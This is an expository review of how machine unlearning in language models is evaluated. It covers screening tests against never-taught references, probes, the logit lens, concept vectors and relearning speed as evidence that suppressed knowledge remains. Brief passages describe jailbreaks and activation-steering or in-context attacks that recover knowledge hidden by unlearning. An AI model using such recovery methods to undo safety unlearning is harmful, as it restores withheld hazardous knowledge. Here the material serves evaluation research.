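An experiment in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) provides this comparison. It used nine openly available models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights. Each model was trained on eight facts about made-up subjects, mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text. The model was meant to forget four of the facts later and keep the other four. Because the facts were invented, no model could have known them beforehand.

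They then made a never-taught reference by repeating the same training without the four facts to be forgotten. The four facts to be kept make the task harder, because without them an experimenter could unlearn perfectly by going back to the base model from before the training. Yang and Yeung repeated all this with five random seeds per model, which gave 45 combinations of model and seed that they call cells.

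They produced 16 or 20 unlearned models, called candidates, in each cell, 820 in total. Some came from gradient ascent and NPO, and others from training the model to match the base model's answers on the forgotten facts. Two further methods change the weights directly. One subtracts the change that learning the facts had caused, and the other, used in some models, switches off selected weights.

A common way to judge such candidates is to compare their probabilities with those of the reference on the wordings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung took the candidates that did well on this criterion and measured their surprise (the negative log-probability of the correct answer) on paraphrases used in neither step. Lower surprise means that the model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

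On average, these candidates gave the paraphrased facts a log-probability 2.82 nats higher than a model that had never learned them would (95% interval 2.48 to 3.16), which makes an answer about 17 times more probable. The candidates matched that reference model on the familiar wordings, but paraphrases could still bring out the knowledge, so the usual criterion had rewarded suppression.

### Comparing forgotten facts with facts never taught

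Outside such experiments there is usually no reference model. Yang and Yeung therefore devised a screening test that does without one, and used the reference only to check it. For each candidate, the test has four steps:

1. Measure the candidate's surprise at each forgotten fact, using unfamiliar paraphrases, and subtract the base model's surprise at the same fact.
2. Do the same for other invented facts that no model was ever taught.
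3. Rank all the differences from lowest to highest.
4. Reject the candidate if the forgotten facts are too near the bottom of the ranking for chance to explain.

Comparison with the never-taught facts separates forgetting from general damage. Suppose a candidate's surprise at the forgotten facts equals the base model's, but unlearning has raised its surprise at never-taught facts by 2 nats. The candidate then does 2 nats better on the forgotten facts than expected from the general damage, so some knowledge probably remains, even though the zero difference from the base model would suggest forgetting. Subtracting the base model's surprise accounts for some answers being more predictable than others from the start.

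Yang and Yeung say that gradient ascent and NPO overshoot, because these methods made the forgotten facts far more surprising than the reference did. Yet the test rejected between 77% and 87% of the candidates from these two methods and from the one that imitates the base model. This may be because a method that makes all invented facts more surprising can overshoot the reference and still leave the forgotten facts better known than the other invented ones. The two methods that act on the weights made the model forget more evenly across wordings but did more harm to the facts it was meant to keep.

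The test needs enough facts to rank. With four forgotten facts and four never-taught ones, the ranking can arrange the two kinds in 70 ways, all equally likely by chance. The most extreme result puts all four forgotten facts at the bottom and has a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014. For a single candidate, that would be below the usual threshold of 0.05. But testing 20 candidates at 0.05 would reject about one by chance even if all had forgotten the facts. The correction that Yang and Yeung applied therefore requires the strongest result among 20 to have a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Since the lowest possible p-value is 0.014, no candidate could fail, however much it remembered, and the test rejected none of the 820 candidates with this design.

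With 16 never-taught facts, there are 4,845 possible arrangements, so the smallest p-value is about 0.0002. The test then rejected 498 of the 820 candidates, and 238 of these had the most extreme ranking possible. Eight never-taught facts would have been enough to make rejection possible. Adding never-taught facts is easy because the evaluator only has to run the models on more questions, whereas adding forgotten facts means changing what the model originally learned. Even when rejection is possible, though, a test with four forgotten facts could easily miss a small residue.

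Yang and Yeung checked the test on models whose state they knew, using held-out wordings. It rejected the model that still knew the facts in all 45 cells and accepted the never-taught reference in 44. In a separate check with the ordinary paraphrases, it accepted the reference in 43. A model with its knowledge fully intact is the easiest to catch, and even 45 successes out of 45 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%, possibly more, since the cells come from only nine models.

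Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts, meaning that their surprise at forgotten and never-taught facts changed by nearly the same amount. The typical gap between the two changes was 1.93 nats. Some of these candidates probably kept knowledge that four facts were too few to reveal. Others may have forgotten too much, which the test cannot detect because it checks only for too little forgetting. Deliberate suppression can also defeat certification based only on outputs. Yang and Yeung confirmed this with models that passed all their output tests in 12 of 45 cells although the knowledge was intact.

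### How much do two retrained models differ?

Calling two models equivalent requires a tolerance at least as large as the variation between retraining runs. Two models trained on the same data differ because of rounding differences between runs. Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference model three times in one cell for each family and compared the rebuilt models' surprisal on each fact. In the median family, 90% of the differences were below 0.93 nats, and this threshold ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families.

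A difference of 0.93 nats makes an answer about 2.5 times more probable, and a candidate that differs from one reference by this much may be as good as a second reference. The residue of 2.82 nats on paraphrases is about three times as large, so retraining noise is unlikely to explain it. However, the tolerances are uncertain because there are only three rebuilt models per family.

Many evaluations don't measure this noise. According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), researchers often train one model and then repeat only the unlearning three to ten times. This shows how much the unlearning varies, but not whether the result would hold for another model trained on the same data.

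The experiment also shows how a pass mark can mislead if it isn't checked on the reference. Yang and Yeung first required each candidate to pass the screening test and to have a surprise of at most 0.5 nats on the facts it was meant to keep. A third requirement involved teaching the model the forgotten facts again. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all three requirements, but the never-taught reference met them in only 1 of 45 cells, so the low pass rate doesn't show that unlearning almost never works.

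The pass mark for kept facts was too strict because the models had never learned these facts that well. A candidate could not reasonably be expected to do better than the original trained model it came from, and even that model, before any unlearning, met the mark in only 4 cells. Its median surprise was 1.20 nats.

Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed marks with limits based on the reference's results and the retraining noise in each family. This time 38 candidates passed, in 15 cells. But 29 of them belonged to the Qwen family, which had the noisiest retraining and therefore the loosest limits. Under the tightest limits for any family, only four passed.

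In those 15 cells, the best candidate by the new rules was on average 0.80 nats from the reference on unfamiliar paraphrases, while the best by the usual criterion was 5.17 nats away. Yang and Yeung point out that this comparison is unfair, because the new rules select for closeness on those paraphrases. The 5.17 nats are still strong evidence against the usual criterion, which can select a model that is far from the reference when the wording changes. The new rules also need a reference model, so they are of little use to someone without one.

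### Facts that a model can work out

The screening test assumes that forgotten facts will be about as surprising to the model as facts it was never taught. This assumption fails when the model can infer a forgotten fact from the facts left in place. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studies such cases with family relations. A model may no longer state who someone's mother is, but it can still deduce the answer if it knows the person's father and the father's wife.

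Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that an invented man, Tavin Orrel, was born in the town of Velmora. In one case, the retained text says that he was born in the same town as his sister, and that she was born in Velmora. A reference model that was never taught his birthplace could work it out from these clues, so low surprise at the answer doesn't show that the forgetting failed. In another case, the retained text has no such clues, and the same low surprise would show that the model still remembers. If all the evaluator's measurements are the same in both cases, no rule based on them can give the right verdict in both.

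Yang and Yeung prove that, without a reference model, an evaluator can reliably pick out an adequately unlearned candidate only if the available measurements determine how unlikely the forgotten facts would be under the reference model. These measurements are how unlikely the forgotten facts are under each candidate, how unlikely never-taught facts are under the original trained model, and the results of teaching the candidates again. The proof depends on strong assumptions, such as that relearning correctly identifies a good candidate among those that have forgotten enough. The theorem doesn't rule out success with other kinds of access, such as inspecting the weights.

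This limit affects TOFU's invented authors. Yang and Yeung applied their test to TOFU with the model Phi-1.5, using 40 forgotten and 40 never-taught questions, which were enough facts for the test. The never-taught reference model's surprise on the forgotten answers was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, because their style makes them easy to predict from the answers about other authors. Surprise was about 8 nats on new questions of a similar kind. No realistic amount of forgetting could close this gap, and the test rejected all 16 candidates with each of three seeds. It would presumably have rejected a perfectly unlearned model too. TOFU's own measure, forget quality, avoids this problem because it uses the reference model directly.

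An evaluator can estimate in advance whether a fact is of this kind. Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence from the retained text in the base model's prompt and measure the fact's surprisal (its negative log probability). They then subtract the fact's surprisal under the model that learned it. If the result is close to zero, the evidence is enough to infer the fact, and the screening test is unsuitable. In an experiment that varied how easily a model could infer the facts, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true value. Its average error was 1.7 nats, so it is better at sorting clear cases than borderline ones. The evaluator also has to know which retained texts are relevant, which would be difficult if the model was trained on a large part of the internet.

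*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, makes the common argument that current benchmarks can confirm that unlearning has failed but can't certify that it has succeeded. The evidence from paraphrases fits the claim about success. The claim about failure needs qualifying because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, a correct answer that the model can infer from other texts is not a failure if the aim was only to delete particular documents.

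### Testing the measures themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 measures of forgetting can be trusted, using TOFU and a Llama model with 1 billion weights. They trained 30 models on data that included the forget set's 400 questions and answers, and 30 on data that did not. They varied the training so that the measures would not rely on superficial differences. Some models with the knowledge learned it from paraphrases or biographies, while some without it learned celebrity biographies or false answers to the same questions.

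They call a measure *faithful* if it gives higher scores to the models that have the knowledge. They quantify this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores above a randomly chosen model without it. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A measure is *robust* if its result still holds after further tests when it indicates that a model has forgotten something. Dorna and colleagues took about 400 unlearned models and, for each measure, kept those that counted as successful on that measure and were still useful for other purposes. They then compressed these models to 4 bits per weight, which adds no information about the forget set. If the score on a measure rose afterwards, that measure had probably failed to detect some remaining knowledge. They also trained the models on the forget set again and checked whether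 the score rose faster than for a never-taught model. The overall result for each measure is the harmonic mean of its faithfulness and robustness, which is low if either is low.

The best measure overall was *extraction strength*, the largest fraction of the true answer that a model can complete correctly when given the tokens before it. A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer has an extraction strength of 15/20, or 0.75. A version of TOFU's truth ratio was the most faithful measure but less robust, mainly because unlearned models often regained the knowledge faster than the never-taught model. ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, had a faithfulness of only 0.79. A model can score well on it by reproducing the standard phrasing of an answer while getting the fact wrong.

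*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with 13 measures on the image-and-text model LLaVA 1.5. The table compares the main results. A dash means the study did not include the measure.

| Measure | Faithfulness (text) | Overall (text) | Faithfulness (images and text) | Overall (images and text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.85 | – | – |
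| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the true answer | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | – | – | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Truth ratios compared with the reference's | – | – | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Of the three measures in the table with results for both settings, the truth ratio was the most faithful for text and the least faithful for images and text, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the best measure in one study will be the best elsewhere. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the choice of test task matters too. The 0.99 in the last row is high, as expected, because that measure has direct access to a never-taught reference.

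Even a faithful measure can mislead if a lower score always counts as better. When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods by forgetting and general usefulness, gradient difference came first. Its forgetting score was 0.97, far above the 0.31 of a reference model that was never taught the material, so it had done much more than remove the knowledge. When they also scored how closely each model resembled the reference in what its probabilities reveal about its training data, gradient difference came last.

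The test of faithfulness included no models with suppressed knowledge. All 60 had either learned the facts normally or never learned them. A measure with an AUROC of 0.95 on this test is therefore good at detecting knowledge that has not been suppressed, but may still miss suppressed knowledge. The robustness tests do address suppression, but only by compressing the models or training them again, which requires access to more than their answers.

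## What do measurements inside the model add to the scores?

Anyone who has a model's weights can look for a fact inside the model as well as ask the model about it. Researchers do this with linear probes, the logit lens, comparisons of activations, and concept vectors in the weights. These methods can find knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's answers, but they can also mislead. Until recently, few researchers had checked them on models known to contain suppressed knowledge.

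### Reading a fact from the activations

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To test whether a model still holds the birthplaces of certain people, we give it prompts such as "Anna Berg was born in the city of", record the activations of one layer at the last token, and train the classifier to predict the city from them. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations for each city and picks the city with the highest sum. We test it on people it did not see in training. If it predicts their cities correctly more often than chance, the information is present in the activations, even if the model answers wrongly. If the knowledge were gone, the probe should do no better than it does on a reference model that was never taught the birthplaces.

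A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy can reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. Each token has hundreds or thousands of activations, so a classifier trained on a few dozen examples can memorise the examples. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and compares the two accuracies. If the probe scores 90% on the real task and 70% on the random one, much of the 90% may be memorisation.

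All prompts about one person should also go into the same set, either training or test. If "Anna Berg was born in" is in the training set and "Anna Berg grew up in" is in the test set, the probe can learn to match her name to a city in training and give the same city in the test. It would then succeed even on a model that contains no information about her.

A probe can also fail even when the model still has the knowledge. The activations may contain it in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or it may still be stored in the weights but no longer appear in the activations.

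The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in 2020. It applies the model's last step, which turns activations into next-token probabilities, to an earlier layer, and shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. It needs no training. If a fact is suppressed near the output, the right answer may become probable in the middle layers and improbable again at the end. If the fact is gone, no layer should favour the right answer more than the same layer does in a reference model that was never taught the fact.

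A low reading is weaker evidence that the model has lost the knowledge than a high reading is that the model has kept it. Middle layers may not represent information in the form that the last step uses, and an unlearning method may make the answer improbable at every layer without deleting what the model learned.

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) treat a low logit-lens reading as confirmation that knowledge has really been removed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on test questions in seven languages, then used RMU on a single layer to make it forget the chemistry questions. Changing layer 30 of 32 affected neither the score nor the logit-lens reading. When they changed layer 9 instead, the probability the lens gave to the correct answer in English fell from 29.39% to 1.50%, and accuracy fell from 86% to 2%.

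The model scored 12% in English before it was trained on the questions, so a score of 2% means that unlearning pushed accuracy below its starting level. This suggests that something other than removal happened. The low logit-lens reading may have the same cause.

### Concept vectors

The early case against judging unlearning by behaviour alone came from Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They looked for knowledge in the weights themselves. The output o of a layer's feed-forward part is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

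o = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are part of the model's weights, while the multipliers m depend on the prompt. Multiplying a vector v by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens sometimes share a theme. For one vector in LLaMA2-7B-chat, the top tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Row", "wand" and "magic". Hong and colleagues call this vector a *concept vector* for Harry Potter.

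LLaMA2-7B-chat has 352,256 such vectors, too many to read. The researchers discarded 30% of them with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly each of the rest expressed a concept, and reviewed the top-rated ones by hand. They then added random noise to each remaining vector and kept the vector only if the noise changed the model's answers about its concept but left answers about other concepts much the same. This left 105 vectors in LLaMA and 180 in a second model, OLMo-7B.

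If unlearning had erased Harry Potter, the vector should no longer favour tokens from the books. Hong and colleagues found that existing methods stopped the models from producing the information but barely changed the vectors. Damaging a concept vector directly did remove the associated knowledge. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) that brought back forgotten information also increased the multipliers on the concept vectors, so the models were apparently using the old vectors again. The peer-reviewed version, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), draws the same conclusion.

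The noise test makes this stronger evidence than a probe would be, because it shows that the model used these vectors to answer. An intact vector shows that part of the machinery for producing the knowledge is still there. But the model may also store it elsewhere, so a changed vector would not show that the knowledge is gone. Hong and colleagues chose concepts that they could locate in a single vector, and they acknowledge that their benchmark may omit other vectors and concepts that have no such vector.

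### When the representation survives

Studies from 2026 report a similar gap between outputs and internal representations. Programming libraries retire old functions, and developers may want a code-writing model to stop suggesting them. *Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) describes tests of four unlearning methods on compressed models with about 7 billion weights. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes distinguished the retired functions from the current ones as well as they did in the base model. Brief further training also brought the retired functions back, in two model families and for two libraries.

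The further training is good evidence that the methods had hidden something. The probes alone would be weaker evidence, because a model that had never seen the old functions might still represent their names differently from those of the new functions. Only a comparison with such a model could show how much of the probes' success came from remaining knowledge.

Image classifiers show how much this matters, because they are cheap enough to retrain without the forgotten data. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made classifiers forget one class of photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, or from CIFAR-100, which has 100. They then trained linear probes on the last layer of activations. All the unlearned models in the table recognised the forgotten class at most 0.2% of the time in their own answers. The table shows how often a probe recognised it:

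| Model | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Never taught the class | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| Unlearned with SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% |

On CIFAR-10, a probe could recognise the class from the never-taught classifier's activations 77% of the time, even though that classifier had never seen a picture of the class. A network that has learned to tell cats from lorries has features that also help with dogs, and the probe learns what a dog is from its own labelled examples. Only probe accuracy above that of the never-taught model suggests that a model has retained something it was taught about the class.

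On CIFAR-10, that excess is about 15 points for random labels and for SalUn, which also uses random labels but changes only the weights that seem most relevant to the class. SCRUB and NegGrad+ show no excess. On CIFAR-100, the never-taught model scores higher than the original and every unlearned model. Gao, Unal and colleagues correctly report that the features remain highly informative after unlearning, but for several of these methods, comparison with their own never-taught model shows that this is not a sign of remaining knowledge.

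In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast with a different recovery measure. After unlearning with SalUn and two variants, the forgotten class on CIFAR-10 was about 52 points more recoverable than from a model never taught that class. On CIFAR-100, it was about equally recoverable from both. They also tested a network with random, untrained weights to see how much could be recovered from image texture without any learning.

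### Comparing whole sets of activations

Some researchers compare all of a model's activations with those of a reference model instead of looking for a particular fact. A common measure is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For each model, the researcher makes a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of pictures. CKA measures how well the two tables agree. A value of 1 means both models arrange the pictures in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and lower values mean less agreement.

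In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten classifiers without the forgotten class, to allow for differences between retraining runs. They measured how closely other models' representations of pictures of that class resembled those of the ten. Another retrained model, held out as a check, scored 0.800. Two unlearned models, one made with SCRUB and one with SSD, never recognised the class but scored only 0.517 and 0.603. Both had forgotten the class by the usual standard, but neither represented the pictures as a retrained model would.

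This difference may have causes other than remaining knowledge, because CKA falls when a method does too little, too much or something unrelated. The original model, which still recognised the class, scored 0.580, higher than SCRUB. The Amnesiac method scored only 0.087, but it would be odd to conclude that it left more knowledge than no unlearning at all. The UNSIR method scored 0.017, but it had damaged the classifier so badly that accuracy on the other classes fell to 28%. Yong and colleagues correctly take a low value as a sign of inconsistency with retraining, but the claim of "not gone" in their title needs other evidence.

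They also measured *drift*, the average change in activations from the original model to the altered one. If unlearning resembles retraining, both should move the activations in about the same direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. For pictures of the forgotten class, SCRUB scored 0.925, almost as high as the held-out retrained model's 0.956. For the other classes, it scored −0.280, against 0.543 for the retrained model. SCRUB therefore moved activations for the forgotten class in roughly the same direction as retraining does, but moved those for the other classes partly the opposite way.

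### What it takes to link a score to an internal measure

Suppose an evaluator applies unlearning to ten models and finds that those with lower scores also have lower probe accuracy. This might only mean that stronger unlearning lowers both. To treat low probe accuracy as a sign that knowledge has been removed, the evaluator needs to take both measurements on models whose true state is known, including some in which the knowledge is present but suppressed. The link between probe accuracy and removal must also hold for unlearning methods that weren't used to establish it, since it may otherwise be peculiar to one method.

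Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometry of Ignorance* how such a link can fail to carry over. They asked ten models about a familiar subject, Harry Potter, and an unfamiliar one, the invented authors in TOFU. They took the activations for each question and subtracted the activations for the same question with the identifying names replaced. In all ten models, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter and were more scattered for the invented authors. Part of this contrast may be due to the topics, since the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world.

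Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and tried to recover the knowledge. When they put examples in the prompt, greater scatter went with less recovery. When they instead pushed the activations towards the forgotten concept, greater scatter on a related measure went with more recovery (both correlations were about 0.5 in size). They suggest that the two kinds of attack exploit the activations differently, but say they have not tested this. A measure that separates known from unknown concepts therefore doesn't directly show how easily someone could recover an unlearned one.

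### Models whose true state is known

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) is the most direct test of internal measures so far. The experiment used 156 invented people, each with a birthplace drawn from 12 cities whose names are single tokens. Some models learned the birthplaces of 108 people and later had to forget 48 of those birthplaces. No model learned anything about the remaining 48 people, who served as controls. The base models were GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 596 million.

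From these, Kaleem built three kinds of comparison model:

- The *present* model learned all 108 birthplaces and never underwent unlearning.
- The *absent* model is the never-taught reference, trained from the same base model without the 48 facts.
- The *suppressed* models started as the present model and underwent NPO with their lower layers frozen.

We know the state of the suppressed models because some of their layers were frozen. In one version of GPT-2, only the last of 12 layers could change, so for any prompt, the activations up to that layer are exactly the same as in the present model. The lower layers therefore still encode whatever they encoded about the 48 people, however rarely the model gives the right city.

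Comparing these models with ordinary unlearned ones would be misleading if some had forgotten more or been damaged more. Kaleem therefore evaluated every model at the earliest point in unlearning where it met three conditions. Accuracy had to be at most 15% on the forgotten facts, and it had to be at least 80% of the present model's on the facts to be kept. Perplexity on ordinary sentences (the exponential of the average loss per token) could be at most 1.2 times the present model's, which allows the loss to rise by about 0.18 nats.

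Few ordinary methods met these conditions. On GPT-2, two of three NPO runs met them, but gradient difference and RMU did not. On Qwen3, RMU barely met them after a longer run than planned. NPO failed at first, so Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35 times for a second attempt. The Qwen3 comparisons therefore include NPO models whose general damage exceeded the original limit.

This single-author preprint uses a very simple setting, with two models that are tiny by current standards and facts that are each a single word. A larger model may respond differently to unlearning, because its knowledge of biology consists of many connected facts learned from many texts.

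An error in an earlier, unpublished version of the study also shows how a software fault can look like lost capability. When GPT-2 processed several prompts together, filler tokens added to the shorter ones shifted the positions assigned to their words. The present model scored only 38% on the facts it was later meant to forget. After Kaleem corrected the positions, the same model scored 100%.

### Which measures found the suppressed facts

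Kaleem summarised each comparison with an AUROC calculated over individual facts, where 0.5 means the measure cannot distinguish a model from the never-taught reference. For the suppressed models, accuracy gave 0.52 to 0.55 on the forgotten questions and 0.51 to 0.58 on paraphrases, while probes, the logit lens and relearning gave 0.65 to 1.00. Other never-taught models trained with different random seeds stayed close to 0.5 on most measures.

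The matching conditions partly determine the first result, because they limited accuracy on the forgotten questions to 15%. If each fact counts as either right or wrong, the AUROC against a reference that gets none right can be at most 0.5 + 0.15/2 = 0.575, whatever the model's lower layers contain. The paraphrases are better evidence because the matching conditions did not include them. Someone who reworded the questions would still have had little chance of noticing the suppression.

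The design also makes some of the internal measures' successes unsurprising. A probe on a frozen layer receives exactly the same activations in the suppressed model as in the present model, so if it finds the facts in the present model, it must also find them in the suppressed one. The probe on the last layer is a harder test because unlearning changed that layer, but it still gave 0.81 to 0.89 across the two models. The suppressed models represent only one way of hiding knowledge, though, and a measure that passes this test may miss knowledge hidden in other ways.

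To show how far an unlearned model lies between the reference and the present model, Kaleem also converted each reading into a position:

position = (reading of the model − reading of the absent model)/(reading of the present model − reading of the absent model)

Suppose a probe identifies the right city for 10% of the forgotten people in the absent model, 75% in the present model and 17% in an unlearned model. The unlearned model's position is (17 − 10)/(75 − 10) = 0.11, which means it has kept 11% of the difference that the original training made to the probe's accuracy. This calculation resembles the correction for guessing that replaces the chance rate with the never-taught score, but it uses an internal reading instead of a test score.

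### Probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem checked the measures on the comparison models, then applied them to NPO and RMU. The table gives the AUROC against the never-taught reference. The figures are for Qwen3, except the relearning range for the suppressed models, which covers both GPT-2 and Qwen3.

| Measure | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
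| Highest logit-lens reading in the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy gained by relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The probes detected almost no trace of the facts. The NPO models' positions were 0.01 to 0.11, and RMU's was 0.00 at a layer three quarters of the way through the model. The logit lens, however, still detected part of the answer in RMU's middle layers.

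The relearning test leads to the opposite conclusion from the probes. Kaleem trained each model again on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half, compared with training on people it had never been taught. On Qwen3, the NPO models had positions of 0.70 to 0.84 on this measure, and RMU had 3.2. The two tests also disagreed for the two NPO models on GPT-2, where the probe results were near the reference level but relearning gave AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61.

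Both verdicts can be true, because a probe reads activations and relearning changes weights. Unlearning may scramble the activations so much that no weighted sum of them reveals the city, but leave most of the weights close to their old values, so that a little training restores the facts. Kaleem suggests this explanation but did not test it. If it is right, a probe score at the reference level shows that the model no longer represents the fact in a simple form for those prompts, but the weights may still hold it. The NPO models' logit-lens readings also fell below the reference, so a low reading can't confirm removal in the way Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu assumed.

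The relearning evidence is strong for RMU but weaker for NPO. With 48 facts per model, chance can typically shift an AUROC by up to about 0.06, and the NPO values on Qwen3 are only 0.08 to 0.11 above 0.5. Kaleem treats an AUROC of 0.58 from relearning as a success, but treats the same value from paraphrases as a failure to separate models. All three NPO runs on Qwen3 and both on GPT-2 gave values above 0.5, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But only one never-taught model was put through relearning, so nobody knows how much this measure varies between such models.

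RMU's position of 3.2 shouldn't be taken to mean that it kept more than three times the original knowledge. The present model already answers nearly all the questions correctly, so further training can hardly improve its accuracy. If the present and absent models gain almost the same amount, the formula's denominator is close to zero and the position can become very large. Kaleem warns that the relearning position is unstable in such cases.

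### Why the amount of drift is a poor guide

An earlier version of the study used a simpler rule, which counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if their activations had moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the control people. For example, if activations moved an average of 6 units for the forgotten facts and 3 for the controls, the ratio would be 2 and the change would count as specific.

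Kaleem tested this rule on LEACE, a method that edits activations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property from them, in this case the city. After the edit, probe accuracy on the forgotten people's cities was 0% at every layer. LEACE is therefore a known case of removal, though only of linearly readable information. It doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't remove the knowledge itself in the sense used here.

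The rule still rejected LEACE at every layer of GPT-2, where the ratios were between 1.08 and 1.40, and at some layers of Qwen3. LEACE applies the same edit to every activation it receives, so it probably also moved the activations for the control people, whose prompts ask for a city too. On Qwen3, the rule accepted the last layer of a suppressed model, with a ratio of 1.60, although the 27 layers below were unchanged and still encoded the facts. The probes found almost no trace of the facts in either the RMU or the NPO models, but the rule accepted RMU and rejected every NPO model.

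The ratio measures how far the activations moved but not whether the information in them changed. A linear probe can fail to read a fact after a small movement in one direction, yet still read it after a large movement in another.

### Forgotten answers below the never-taught level

One measure, which needs only the output probabilities, flagged every unlearned model in the study. Kaleem compared the log-probability that each unlearned model gave the forgotten city with the log-probability from a reference model that was never taught it. The AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.17 for every suppressed, NPO and RMU model, so the unlearned models usually gave the right city a much lower probability than the reference did. This is *over-suppression*. There is no reason for a model that never learned that Anna Berg was born in Paris to give Paris an especially low probability.

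The reference itself gave the right city a surprisingly low probability. If it had divided its probability evenly among the 12 cities, the right one would have had a log-probability of −2.5 nats, but the average was −9.0 nats in GPT-2 and −11.4 in Qwen3. Training on the other people had presumably taught the reference to name one city with great confidence, and for unknown people it usually named a wrong one. An evaluator who compared unlearned models with random guessing would therefore have found over-suppression even in the reference, which had nothing to suppress.

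Part of the drop in unlearned models is general damage. To separate it out, Kaleem used the control people, much as Yang and Yeung used facts that no model was taught. Only the drop beyond that of the control people is specific to the forgotten facts. The table shows how far the log-probability of the right city fell below the reference, in nats:

| Model | General damage | Further drop for forgotten facts | Total |
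|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed, last layer trained | 14.1 | 22.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-2, NPO, one run | 15.9 | 7.8 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3, suppressed, last layer trained, one run | 20.6 | 38.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3, NPO, one run | 14.6 | 31.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

For NPO on GPT-2, general damage accounts for two thirds of the total drop. Without the control people, an evaluator would have estimated the specific effect at 23.7 nats, about three times too high. RMU did hardly any general damage by this measure. The estimate is 1.2 nats, which is compatible with zero. But RMU made the forgotten answers about 800 times less probable than general damage can explain. For every unlearned model, the specific drop was too large to be due to chance variation between facts.

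Over-suppression shows that someone has interfered with the model, but not that the knowledge is still there. All the unlearned models had it, and no method in the study both removed the facts from the weights and pushed the answers down. The measure also requires a matched reference model that was never taught the facts, so someone who can only query a commercial model usually can't use it, even if the company reveals log-probabilities.

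The gap of 2.82 nats that Yang and Yeung found is the opposite of Kaleem's effect, though Kaleem describes the two as the same. Yang and Yeung's gap was a shortfall in surprise, meaning that their unlearned models assigned too much probability to the right answers, which is a sign of residual knowledge, whereas Kaleem's models assigned them too little. Both papers describe their results as "below" the never-taught level, which hides the difference in sign.

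In a real counterpart, Yang and Yeung found that gradient ascent and NPO still overshot after they had tried 32 combinations of settings. In a single model, unlearning could make an answer far too improbable in the wordings used for unlearning and leave it too probable in others.

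## What does the speed of relearning show about what was left?

Relearning tests adapt an old idea from the psychology of memory. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables, let time pass, and then timed himself learning the same lists again. He usually needed less time than at first, even for lists he could no longer recite, so something must have stayed in memory. He expressed the difference as *savings*:

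savings = (original learning time − relearning time)/original learning time

If a list took him 20 minutes at first and 12 minutes the second time, the savings were 40%.

A language model usually has no original learning time for a subject such as biology, because it learned the subject from passages scattered through its training data. Researchers can instead use the time a reference model that was never taught the material needs to learn it with the same training settings. If the reference model needs 400 training steps to answer 80% of a set of questions and an unlearned model needs 60, the savings are (400 − 60)/400 = 85%, which suggests that unlearning left most of the knowledge in place.

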